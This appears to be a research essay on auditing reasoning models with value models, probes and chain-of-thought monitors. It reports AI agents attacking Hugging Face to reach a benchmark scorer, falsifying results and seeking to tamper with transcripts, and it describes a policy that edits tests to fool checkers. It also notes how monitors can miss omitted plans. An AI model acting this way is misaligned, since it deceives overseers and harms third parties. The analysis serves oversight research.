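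A probe takes much less computation to run than a critic. If the policy's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a critic with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. Most of the computation for a probe goes into producing its labels. *Bringing Value Models Back* used about 227,000 runs to measure the values in its test set, and an auditor fitting a probe to a new kind of task might need thousands of runs even for a much smaller set.

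A chain-of-thought monitor is a poorer replacement for the value model because it can read the policy's assessment of its progress only where the chain of thought includes one. The monitor could grade every step itself, but GPT-5 was bad at estimating another policy's chance of success.

### A second opinion

How much a separate scorer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes without noticing, and a scorer misses 20% of mistakes in general. If the scorer's blind spots are unrelated to the policy's, about 20 mistakes go undetected. If the scorer has learned from similar data and misses 70% of the mistakes that fooled the policy, 70 do.

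Critics were never very independent of the policy, since they often start from the same pretrained model and learn to predict the same reward, including any defects in it. Oversight loses more when a process reward model (PRM) trained on human judgements disappears, because its scores can conflict with the reward. But auditors had such PRMs mainly in mathematics, where the labelled data existed.

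A probe can contradict the policy's choice, as Luo and colleagues found in their map and shopping tasks, but it cannot detect a mistake that the hidden states don't reflect. A chain-of-thought monitor is closer to an independent check because the auditor can use another company's model, but the auditor then has to pay for a large model to read everything the policy writes. The monitor also depends on the policy's account of its work, while a PRM that scores a written proof evaluates the work itself.

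### A fixed object to question

An auditor can test a frozen value model on invented cases, such as the edited game scenes that Naderi and colleagues used, and then test the next version on the same cases. Researchers have tested several public models and their own on invented cases, but repeating the test on the next version is harder than it sounds.

If last month's critic gives a half-finished proof a value of 0.6 and this month's critic gives it 0.8, the policy may have improved, the reward may have become easier to earn, or one of the critics may be wrong. The auditor can find out by having both versions of the policy finish the proof many times, but then the evidence comes from the policies rather than the critics. A PRM that scores correctness is better for comparing releases because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the policy. An auditor could run one frozen PRM on every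 release, though its scores might be less reliable if a new policy writes proofs unlike anything in its training data.

A stored policy is also a fixed object. An auditor can give it an invented program to repair and watch what it does, or change a line of its reasoning and let it continue. Probes are less convenient for comparing versions, because the auditor has to fit a new one to each version. The auditor can't use saved chains of thought to answer new questions. Deleting a critic slows the auditor somewhat if the developer keeps the policy, but without the policy the auditor can no longer test its behaviour.

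### A place to stop the system

Value-guided search pauses before each choice, so a person or program could in principle veto a continuation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used these pauses to improve accuracy. There is no public evidence that any developer of a commercial reasoning model has used them for safety.

A continuation's value would be a poor reason to veto it. A low value means the continuation is unlikely to earn the reward, but it may still be harmless. A continuation that edits the tests may have the highest value, in which case a search that maximizes value would choose it.

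The pause also doesn't require a value model. Any program that runs a policy can stop it every 500 tokens. When an agent uses software tools, each command is a natural place to stop, because the program can hold the command until a monitor approves it. The monitor can read the command, the reasoning before it, or both. Researchers could run a probe at the same points with almost no extra compute.

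False alarms limit how strict these checks can be. If a run has 1,000 checkpoints and the monitor wrongly flags each one 0.1% of the time, it will interrupt about 63% of harmless runs. A developer could have a slower, better monitor review each flag, but this would add delay and computation.

### The policy that edits the tests

The earlier example had two policies with the same value: policy A fixes a bug 90% of the time, while policy B edits the tests 90% of the time and fools the checker. Each of the three tools would give an auditor something different:

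| Tool | Policy A | Policy B | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 0.9 | 0.9 | It can't separate them even when it is perfectly accurate |
| Probe for expected reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | The same, because it has the same target |
| Reader of the chain of thought | A plan to fix the bug | A plan to edit the tests, if the policy writes one | The policy leaves the plan out, or the reader accepts an excuse for it |

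The auditor could do better by fitting a second probe to a different target. After each of a few hundred runs, the auditor would restore the original tests and record whether the program really worked, then fit the second probe to those results. For policy A, both probes should give about 0.9. For policy B, the reward probe should still give 0.9 but the second probe should give about 0, and that gap would be a warning. Two value models could produce the same gap, and both versions need a trustworthy checker for at least some examples. If that checker is fast, the developer should use it as the reward, so the method makes most sense where the better check is slow, such as expert review.

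In this example, the auditor could also check which files the policy changed. The list of changed files would show the tampering whether or not the policy wrote about it.

Official documentation would probably not distinguish the two policies. Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act (2024), the technical documentation for a general-purpose AI model must cover its training methods, key design choices and, where applicable, "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. For either policy, a provider could truthfully write that its model is designed to produce programs that pass their tests. The Annex does not explicitly require providers to keep a critic or to report what the policy learned to do for the reward.

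### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises, over three visits, investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outside auditors can do when they have raw chains of thought but no value model.

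The team had about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident.

OpenAI's first selections of transcripts, about 285 in total, contained only around 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. On the third visit, the team received a fuller set, which it estimates covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. The team learned only then that some agents had falsified the recorded results of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsifications, and the ones the team found were small, obvious tests.

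The investigators had AI agents label the motives that 100 of the attackers stated in their reasoning as they joined. An attacker could have several motives, and 97 wanted information about the benchmark's scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the labeling agents picked a main motive for each attacker, about 60% were after the scorer and 30% after solutions or records.

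METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. The hedge is appropriate because the team had no time to check the labels carefully, and the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Many attackers also had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Still, their actions support the conclusion, because some agents risked their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer. An agent that only wanted to copy a solution would have had little reason to do that.

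A stronger test would have been to give the main model the same tasks, tell it exactly how the scoring worked, and check whether it still joined the attack. But the model was unavailable, so the investigators could only read what it had already written.

METR also couldn't read most of the transcripts itself, because many ran to millions of tokens. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them, and estimates that this used about $400,000 in free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so it was not an ideal reviewer. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

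The team was therefore less sure about concealment than about the broad course of events. Its searches found only rare and weak signs that agents meant to deceive people, but METR says stronger examples may exist. A search for agents trying to manipulate their own chains of thought found none, even though at least 20% of the agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts in some way. METR suggests that OpenAI's effort not to train on chains of thought may explain this, but isn't sure.

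### What a value model would have added

The agents' reasoning contained value judgements, some of which were probably wrong. Many agents had found an answer that the scorer would accept, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and that just having seen the answer had ruined their chances. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational", and agreed to end its run early to help the others. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so these agents could have passed by submitting the answer.

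A value model that predicted the actual reward would not have revealed this mistake. Its estimate for an agent that had the answer would be near 1 if the agent was about to submit it and near 0 if the agent was about to give up. Neither number would show the false belief that explains the behaviour, so the wrong estimate in the text was more useful to auditors here than a correct one from a critic would have been.

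A critic could still have helped auditors in another way. A sharp drop in its estimate when an agent volunteered for a risky experiment would have been a sign that the agent was not simply pursuing its own reward. Auditors could have searched all 1,300 transcripts for such drops instead of asking an AI model to read everything. OpenAI redacted some details of the main model's training, so it is unknown whether that model ever had a critic.

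The investigation's terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the question on which a critic or PRM might have been most informative. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, notes that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope too.

Readers of the public report get less evidence than the investigators had. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it considered how the report might affect developers' willingness to invite outsiders in future. A LessWrong commenter on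 *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for access and editorial independence like those of US transport accident investigators.

The raw reasoning helped the investigation but did not stop the attack. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it is now putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring so it can intervene faster.

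### The three objects compared

| Test | Value model | Probe on hidden states | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Several PRMs and a few critics are public, but apparently none from closed frontier reasoning models | Needs the policy's weights or the developer's help, plus labelled outcomes | Full text for open models; often only a summary for closed ones, unless the developer admits investigators |
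| Readability | A number with a known target but usually no reasons | The same | Sentences with reasons, though there may be too many for people to read |
| Accuracy | Typical errors above 20 percentage points in mathematics, and weak at ranking next steps | Often good at ranking answers on familiar tasks, much less reliable on new ones | Written verdicts are mostly untested, and some are wrong |
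| Robustness under optimization | Policies have exploited several PRMs used as rewards | Largely untested, and training can change the hidden states it reads | Penalising incriminating remarks can teach a policy to omit them |
| Bearing on behaviour | Direct in search, indirect for a PRM used as a reward, weak for a critic | Mixed, because policies often fail to act on the values it finds | Usually helps monitors predict behaviour, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones |
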